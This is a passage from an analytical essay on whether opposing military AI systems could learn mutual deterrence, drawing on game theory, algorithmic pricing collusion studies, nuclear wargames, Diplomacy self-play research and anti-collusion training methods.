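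Adding exit to that market shows what the programs were spared. A firm left alone there would charge about 1.80 and earn 0.552 per period, against the 0.338 that each firm earns when the two maximise their joint profit. Suppose that one firm sells at cost, earning nothing, for k periods, after which its rival leaves for good. (Because the products differ, the rival could still earn about 0.07 per period in the meantime, so it would leave only if its fixed costs were higher than that.) Predation then pays if

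δᵏ × 0.552 > 0.338.

At δ = 0.95, the predator would be willing to go without profit for nine periods, but at δ = 0.5 it would not do so for even one. Patience therefore makes a predatory price cut more attractive, even though it discourages an ordinary one.

Predatory pricing fails if the rival can come back, or if a new firm enters as soon as prices rise. Similarly, a disarming strike keeps the attacker's later payoff high only if the victim cannot rearm and none of the victim's allies takes its place.

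### When a longer future favours war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, make the general argument that one of two opponents may prefer war even when both have good short-run reasons to settle, because doing better than its opponent today means doing better tomorrow. A settlement divides what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. War can therefore start even if neither side misjudges the other.

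The survival condition gives the same result if attacking lowers the attacker's payoff at first. If d is only 1, c is still 3, w is still 5, and retaliation is impossible, peace is the better choice when δ is below 0.5 and war is better when δ is above 0.5. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the first section, a δ above 0.5 made cooperation possible.

Laboratory subjects behaved as this kind of model predicts. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) had subjects choose between settling and fighting when a fight would change their positions in later rounds. The more the future mattered, the more often they fought. *The Costs of Conflict* objects that models of this type assume war is equally destructive however heavily armed the two sides are. If more weapons mean more destruction, cooperation becomes more likely. The disagreement is about w,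 since a longer future favours war only if the winner has something left worth holding.

A long future can also delay peace even when neither side hopes to disarm the other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation between states into two stages, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. A threat such as "if you shoot down our spy satellites, we will shoot down yours" belongs to the second stage, where patience helps. In the first stage, patience gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with those terms for longer.

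For example, suppose two arrangements are possible. One is worth 4 per period to the first side and 2 to the second, and the other reverses these payoffs. Until they agree, each side gets 1. A side that expects its opponent to give in after n periods does better to hold out than to accept 2 now if δⁿ is greater than one third. It would hold out for at most one period at δ = 0.5, and for up to 21 at δ = 0.95. If each side expects the other to give in first, they can fight for a long time over the terms of a truce, even though both would prefer a truce to fighting. Fearon argues that this account may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than a theory based on enforcement alone.

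Fearon's argument requires care when applied to programs that learn by trial and error, because they do not bargain in his sense. The folk theorem still allows them just as many possible arrangements.

### The fear of being struck first

Even an attacker that expects retaliation may strike if it thinks waiting is worse. The survival condition leaves out this motive because it compares attacking a peaceful opponent with peace. In *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) distinguish the predatory motive, which is the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent, from the pre-emptive motive, which is the wish to avoid being attacked while holding back.

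In the 2008 working version, two groups choose in each period between peace and attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. Call the total discounted payoff F for a side that strikes a peaceful opponent, B for each side if both strike at once, and V for the victim of a surprise attack. Striking first has an advantage, so F is greater than B and B is greater than V. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever

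c/(1 − δ) ≥ F.

This condition does not depend on what happens to the victim, because a side that expects peace never has to consider being attacked.

Now suppose that each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A side whose estimate is only just high enough for restraint has to consider that its opponent's may be a little lower. The opponent has the same worry, and each side's doubt feeds the other's. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that peace then requires

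c/(1 − δ) > F + B − V,

and that this remains true however accurate the estimates become.

Suppose peace is worth 60 in total, attacking a peaceful opponent (F) is worth 50, both sides attacking (B) is worth 0 to each, and being attacked while holding fire (V) is worth −20. Neither side would attack an opponent it knew to be peaceful, because 60 is more than 50. But if each thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold fire, holding fire is worth the average of 60 and −20, which is 20, and attacking is worth the average of 50 and 0, which is 25, so both attack. If the victim of a surprise attack suffered less, so that V was −5, holding fire would be worth 27.5 and neither would attack.

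With full information, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to keep, because they make any war worse for the attacker. When each side fears a surprise attack, more weapons can make peace harder to keep, because they make such an attack much worse for its victim. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that semi-automatic rifles may destabilise a conflict for this reason. Very destructive weapons such as nuclear warheads tend to deter, because striking first brings little advantage if everyone loses everything.

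Unequal strength can also reduce the pressure to strike first, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain from launching one. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make conquering it unattractive.

*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) reaches a related conclusion from a bargaining model. If each side loses little by fighting and the first mover has a large advantage, a side that expects aggression becomes more aggressive. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes it back down. Cheap unmanned weapons that work best in a surprise attack seem to fit the first case.

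### A wargame about nuclear command systems

There have been few nuclear crises, so it is hard to learn from history whether vulnerability makes people strike first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied this with a wargame of 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour seized a border region, and in the second it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

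The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber exploit in the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. Another learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit used them. Many players whose command system was vulnerable said this made them more cautious, sometimes because they doubted their weapons would work.

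The temptation to attack a rival that could not respond did more damage in this game than the fear of being disarmed. An exploit lowers s in the survival condition, but the attacker acts on its own estimate of s, and the players' estimates seem to have been too low. The researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in equally uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, about 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans.

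The game is weaker evidence against the fear of a first strike. A team that suspects its missiles will not launch has little reason to think firing them first would help. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument concerns a side whose weapons work now but may soon be destroyed. Each team only wrote a plan, so no live opponent's preparations could add to its fear. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit far more effective than a real one would probably be. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent was only about six teams.

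Several of the vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons, so that an attack on the command system could not prevent retaliation. One team wanted to emphasise its "dead hand orders" to its neighbour as a warning.

### Forces that survive

The best reply to the survival problem is that nuclear states solved it long ago. They put missiles on submarines and on trucks that keep moving, so that an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all in a first strike. Strategists call these weapons second-strike forces because they let a country retaliate after a first strike.

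A small force can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose that a country has 20 mobile launchers, that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, and that one survivor could inflict the severe war in the table. If the attacker's successes are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is 88 percent. To bring it below 14 percent, the attacker would need a more than 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

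The weak point is the assumption that the 20 are independent, because a cyber attack on the command system could disable them all at once. That is why the exploit in the wargame was so tempting. Better surveillance could have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones might follow mobile launchers continuously while software combines their images with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines.

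Horowitz also gives reasons this may not work. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers would have moved before the weapons arrived. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Monitoring the passages would take a very large number of sensors, and doing so depends on better batteries and electronics as much as on better software. He considers the evidence too thin to settle the question. Even if the forces are safe, a government that believes it could lose them may act on that belief.

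Horowitz expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with automation, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted to take them. If so, the states most likely to hand nuclear decisions to machines are those for which the comparison with pricing algorithms is weakest.

### Whether the victim would retaliate

So far, s has covered both whether the victim's forces survive and whether the victim uses them. If the forces have a 0.5 chance of surviving, the attacker in the first example is deterred only if it thinks there is at least a 0.28 chance that the victim would use surviving forces.

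An attacker might have reason to doubt that its victim will retaliate, because retaliation cannot undo the attack. Suppose the victim gets −5 per period if it gives in and −10 if it fights. Giving in is better, and an attacker that knows this may strike even if it cannot destroy the victim's missiles. Colin has the same difficulty in Aumann's example. A firm in a price war usually does not, because it would lose customers if it left its price unchanged.

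Learning by trial and error could weaken the threat further. A program that tried both retaliating and giving in after a first strike would learn that giving in earns a higher reward, unless retaliation prevented enough later attacks to outweigh its disadvantages. If the first strike decides the war, there are no later attacks to prevent. The designers could add a reward for retaliating, but this would also give the program an incentive to retaliate after a false alarm.

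Governments have tried to solve this problem by automating the decision to retaliate. Horowitz writes that, on most accounts, the Soviet system Perimeter would have contacted the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that transmitted the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

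Such a system makes retaliation more likely after a real attack, but also after a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors.

A threat can also deter even if no one is certain to carry it out. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a dispute over something that neither side values enough to launch a nuclear first strike deliberately. They may still fight a conventional war over it, which could turn nuclear. An attacker must therefore consider the chance of losing control as well as the victim's willingness to retaliate. With stakes like those in the first example, even a modest chance may deter it.

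### Smaller encounters

The comparison with pricing works better for routine confrontations between armed forces. Fighter pilots intercept foreign aircraft near their borders, drones stray or intrude into another country's airspace, and hackers break into government networks. These happen often, and the side that is harmed usually loses an aircraft or some data but can still retaliate. Here s is close to 1, and the ordinary grim-trigger condition applies again.

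There is some evidence that such contact can stay limited. Schneider and colleagues cite case studies, experiments and wargames that found little or no sign that cyber operations made crises more violent.

But the risk of escalation never disappears, and it can either strengthen deterrence or undermine it. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, in which each side gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose that each period of retaliation carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major war that would reduce each side's payoff by 1,000. The expected payoff from mutual defection falls from 1 to 0, and the threshold for cooperation falls from one half to one third, so deterrence looks stronger. But a side also gets 0 if it puts up with the other's raids. With any greater risk of war, it would do better not to retaliate, and its threat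 would lose credibility.

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which he thinks slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy, partly because it is hard to convince an opponent that something software did was an accident.

Cyber intrusions are the hardest of these encounters to classify, because breaking into a port's computers causes a limited loss but doing the same to a nuclear command system may itself be the first strike. Many players in the wargame still chose to attack the neighbour's command system because they thought it less escalatory than their other options.

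## How opposing military systems could learn restraint

Opposing military systems are most likely to learn restraint in routine encounters, where both sides survive a mistake and meet again. Even there, they would start from a worse position than pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues trained each program against the rival it would go on to face, and a bad choice cost only simulated profit. An army cannot train its system against the enemy's actual one, so it would have to use a stand-in or find some other source of restraint.

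No published experiment seems to have trained opposing military agents and then tested whether they deter each other. The closest evidence comes from pricing programs, board games and wargames with human players.

### What military systems decide today

A system can show learned restraint only in decisions that people leave to it, and governments say they will leave it very few about nuclear weapons. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, notes that France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His list does not include Russia. He also thinks there is hardly any evidence yet of how militaries will use recent AI in their nuclear systems, so these statements are evidence only of what governments intend.

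Conventional weapons have more autonomy. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses public data from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities. Armed forces had deployed 14 of them. One is the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to choose it. Some drones of this type can switch between having a person authorise the strike and letting the software carry it out. An opponent who knows that a country owns such a weapon therefore does not know whether a person or the software will make the decision in a particular encounter.

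The systems on the list find targets, patrol, coordinate drones and help commanders plan. People still decide whether to go to war or keep a truce. A learned policy could affect only what happens within the limits they set, such as whether a patrol drone returns fire. Those limits may be loosest in cyber and electronic warfare. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan argues that such attacks will come too fast for people to approve each response.

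Human control can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Horowitz expects periods in which users overrate a new technology and stop looking for its errors. An officer who approves every recommendation without checking it has in effect left the decision to the machine.

In CSIS's 2023 wargames, the players expected people to stay in charge during a crisis. Telling them how much AI their rival used made no statistically significant difference to their first response, although a study with 29 players could miss quite a large effect. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning system could not tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Warning shots can restrain only an opponent that recognizes them as warnings, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues give an example in which a system patrolling a border mistakes them for an attack and returns fire.

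An earlier wargame shows how such misunderstandings might build up. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for the American think tank RAND, says that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems.

The Sasakawa article describes the scenario, which set China against Japan and the United States. Following its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American side could not see the purpose of. An unmanned Japanese cargo ship was later sunk during a Chinese submarine campaign, and China shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

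In this account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. China may have thought that attacking unmanned targets was safe because nobody would die, but its opponents' response killed people. The game is weak evidence about trained systems, since people played it and no machine learned from the outcome. But it suggests that replacing crews with machines can make a first attack seem less risky without limiting the response.

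### What the training rewards

A designer's choice of reward influences whether a system can learn restraint. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the reward can give self-interested agents either shared or opposed interests. Military researchers have an obvious reason to choose opposed interests. *Strategic Maneuver and Disruption with Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Asher, Basak and colleagues, 2022) reviews learning methods that could help friendly forces gain superiority over their adversaries.

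The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that each system maximises its own payoff minus w times its opponent's. At w = 0 it considers only its own side's results. At w = 1 it maximises its lead over the opponent, which makes the game zero-sum. Mutual restraint is then worth 2 − 2w per period, mutual attack is worth 1 − w, and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3. The condition for restraint becomes

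δ ≥ (1 + 2w)/(2 + w).

The threshold rises from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.8 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, restraint is impossible when w exceeds about 0.86. Each side's threshold depends on its own w, so one government cannot secure mutual restraint by choosing a moderate reward if the other trains its system only to get ahead.

Rewarding systems for winning simulated battles has the same effect as w = 1, because the two sides cannot both win. As in the simulated nuclear crises, neither system is then rewarded for a peace that benefits both sides. Penalizing each system for its own side's losses gives both a reason to keep the peace, since both sides lose less if neither attacks. But if the penalty is too heavy, a system may learn to avoid every fight, including retaliation, and its opponent could then attack freely.

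The length of the simulation also affects whether a system learns restraint. If every training run begins in the middle of a battle and ends when one side wins, training never includes a long peace that an attack would end, so the system cannot learn the value of preserving one.

### Learning in live encounters

Systems that kept learning in the field would face the real opponent and consequences. This is the closest match to the pricing experiments, but it would require a great deal of dangerous experimentation. Each pricing program makes about 250,000 random choices in total under Calvano and colleagues' exploration schedule, and armed drones could not choose at random between keeping their distance and opening fire.

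Designers could limit the experiments to harmless variations, such as changes in how closely a drone approaches a foreign aircraft. The system might then learn which approaches draw a response, but it would learn nothing about what follows a missile launch. Similarly, the pricing programs learned about single price cuts but not about longer campaigns.

A safer version would train the systems in simulation and let them keep adjusting in the field, without random moves. Eschenbaum and colleagues tried this with pricing programs that had trained with other partners. Profits started above the competitive level and eventually became fairly high, but this took too long to be practical in a real market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make the same point about Calvano and colleagues' rematched programs, which needed tens of thousands of further periods. At 20 encounters a day, 20,000 periods would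 take almost three years, and the armed forces would lose aircraft and lives to the early mistakes.

For this route to work, both governments would have to let their systems keep learning after deployment. The encounters would also have to be frequent and similar enough for what the systems learn in one to apply in the next. Careful governments may refuse to allow learning after deployment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list changes in a system's behaviour after deployment among the problems that regulation should address, and a military that has tested a weapon thoroughly has good reason to keep its behaviour fixed.

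### Self-play

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so it can play millions of rounds without causing harm. The closest experiment to a military use of self-play involves Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players order their armies and fleets simultaneously, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, but one player's units can still support another's. The game therefore rewards tacit cooperation, although only one player can win outright.

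Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on records of human games did extremely badly against six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent also underperformed against six human-trained agents. Bakhtin and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the game has several equilibria, and that self-play led DORA to one that does not fit the way people play.

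The two-player result is less encouraging for deterrence than it may seem, because self-play is most reliable in two-player zero-sum games, where there is no mutual restraint to learn. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the same average result against any opponent, so the player does not need to have trained with the opponent it meets. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a simplified form of their method finds an equilibrium in such games, but they have no such guarantee for most other games.

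Pricing programs had a similar problem with new partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe two pairs of programs that had settled on the same high price but responded differently when one program cut it. In two examples where the researchers matched a program from one pair with a program from another, the new pair could reach several different outcomes, none of which was the high price both programs had learned.

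If two governments trained their systems separately through self-play, the systems would remain restrained when they first met only if they had learned compatible limits and compatible responses to violations. As with Klein's pricing programs, compatibility is more likely with a few distinct options than with a continuous range of force. Using the same simulator and learning method might help, but it was not enough for the pricing programs.

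### Training against a model of the adversary

A government could try to avoid this problem by modelling its opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) takes this approach to human players, using human data to keep an agent's play close to human play. According to the paper, self-play cannot guarantee good play with people in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. Diplomacy players have left many records of complete games, but armies have few records of serious crises and perhaps none involving the enemy's current software.

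The model also has to capture how the opponent responds, which is harder to observe than its weapons or numbers. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pricing programs in markets with different production costs and then matched them with one another. When the new rival had a different cost from the one in training, the profit gain was on average 72 percent lower than in training. But the drop was largest when the costs were the same or almost the same. The programs failed mainly because they had adapted to another rival's behaviour, so a military system could still learn the wrong behaviour by training against a stand-in with the right number of missiles.

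If the simulated opponent retaliates more than the real one, the system will hold back only until it learns that the real threat is weaker. If the simulated opponent retaliates less, the system will learn to attack and then meet a response it has never experienced. Even a perfect copy of a frozen opponent might not teach restraint, because the system could learn to exploit it, as the best plans did against most frozen pricing programs.

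Designers could train their system against many stand-ins for the opponent, so that the system cannot adapt to just one. This would probably help if the real opponent resembled some of them. But the opponent has good reason to hide how its system responds, and it can change the software after training ends.

### Restraint written in by designers

Programmers can also write the rule themselves, for example by forbidding a system to fire first or limiting its response to the scale of the attack. This avoids most of the difficulties of learning. The punishing policies that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote by hand worked as intended, while most of the learned ones could be exploited.

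The rule still has to distinguish attacks from accidents. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies this problem for coalitions that share control of a deterrent and vote on when to retaliate. A voting rule that makes retaliation easier strengthens deterrence but raises the risk of escalation. Suppose a coalition has four members, each of which independently recognises 80 percent of attacks and mistakes 5 percent of harmless incidents for attacks. If two votes are enough, the coalition retaliates after 97 percent of attacks and 1.4 percent of harmless incidents. If all four must agree, it almost never retaliates by mistake, but it also ignores 59 percent of attacks. Designers face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence a machine needs before it retaliates.

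A written rule can restrain an opponent only if the opponent knows it or discovers it. A government could announce its rule, and a rival could then train its own system against that rule in a simulator. This seems the most practical way to combine design with learning, because one side supplies a fixed threat and the other learns that attacking leaves it worse off. But the rival would search the rule for gaps. For example, a limit on the size of each response might encourage many small attacks. The rival would also have to believe the announcement, because it cannot see which rule a weapon is running.

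A written rule can deter even if neither machine learns anything, as Brown and MacKay's price-matching rule showed. The success of such a rule would therefore not be evidence that two trained systems will find restraint on their own.

### Restraint absorbed from text

Language models may start with some restraint learned from their training data. Rival governments' models would probably share much of this data, including histories of crises and arguments for limits on nuclear weapons. Unlike two separately trained Q-learning programs, the models might therefore treat the same borders and thresholds as limits, as Schelling expected human opponents to do.

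Simmons-Edler and colleagues include demonstrations of Scale AI's Defense Llama in the United States and of the Chinese army's ChatBIT in their list of command-and-control systems. For shared training text to restrain such systems, its influence would have to survive further military training and the instructions each government writes. That is doubtful, because a few lines of instructions strongly changed the prices that language models set. The restraint would also have to depend on what the opponent does, and GPT-5.2's restraint did not seem to in the open-ended crisis games.

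### Anti-collusion remedies in reverse

Methods for breaking up collusion also show what could disrupt restraint between armies. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) tested two changes to how Q-learning programs are trained in Calvano and colleagues' market.

The first change penalizes a program for retaliating. The researchers measure how much a program's behavior after its rival has cut its price differs from its behavior otherwise, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. If a program charges a high price 90 percent of the time after cooperation but only 20 percent of the time after a cut, and a low price the rest of the time, the difference is 0.7. The researchers multiply this by a penalty strength and subtract the result from the program's reward. With the monopoly profit set to 1 and a strength of 0.2, this program would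 lose 0.14 per period.

The other change makes each program also learn, every 100 periods, from five invented events in which it cuts its price and its rival does not respond.

Sivachandran and Paleja compared the combination with rules that an online marketplace could impose to favour cheaper sellers. They trained 20 pairs for three million periods under each condition.

| Condition during training | Average profit gain | Possible military counterpart |
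|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | |
| Marketplace favours sellers with low current prices | 7% | Commanders reward successful attacks |
| Marketplace also considers past prices | 4% | |
| Penalty for retaliating, plus false experience | 0.3% | Training discourages returning fire, and simulated enemies let attacks pass |

Both parts of the combination were necessary. False experience alone left profits close to their original level, and the penalty alone lowered them only partly. When the researchers forced a price cut on programs trained with only a stronger penalty of 0.5, their rivals no longer responded. This suggests that some high prices can outlast the retaliation that is supposed to support them, as critics of the original experiments have argued. The evidence is indirect because the profit comparison used a weaker penalty.

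A safety team could unintentionally remove a deterrent in the same way. To prevent false alarms from turning into battles, the team might penalise a system in training whenever it returned fire. The system would become safer in an accident but less able to deter an attack. If both sides did this, they might remain at peace, but neither side's system would have learned to retaliate if the other side changed its behaviour.

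Poor simulators could give military systems the false experience. In the pricing experiment, invented events alone changed little, probably because the programs also faced real retaliation in the other 100 periods. A military system trained only against passive opponents would face no retaliation to correct what it had learned from false experience.

Changing partners can also break up collusion. It cut the profit gains of frozen pricing programs by about four-fifths. Military systems would face this problem constantly, because any major software update could make two familiar opponents unfamiliar to each other, even if the update had nothing to do with retaliation. A government that wanted to preserve restraint would have to test each new version against the other side's system, or at least against a good copy of it.

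Eschenbaum and colleagues advise competition authorities to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, because this can allow collusion to continue when an algorithm's partner changes. Governments that want restraint could coordinate in a similar way by agreeing on which acts count as attacks, giving notice of major updates, and running their systems against each other in a shared simulator. Horowitz points to existing steps towards common standards, including a political declaration on responsible military AI that 60 countries have endorsed. Joint testing would go much further, but each government would learn how the other's system responds and could use that knowledge to plan an attack.
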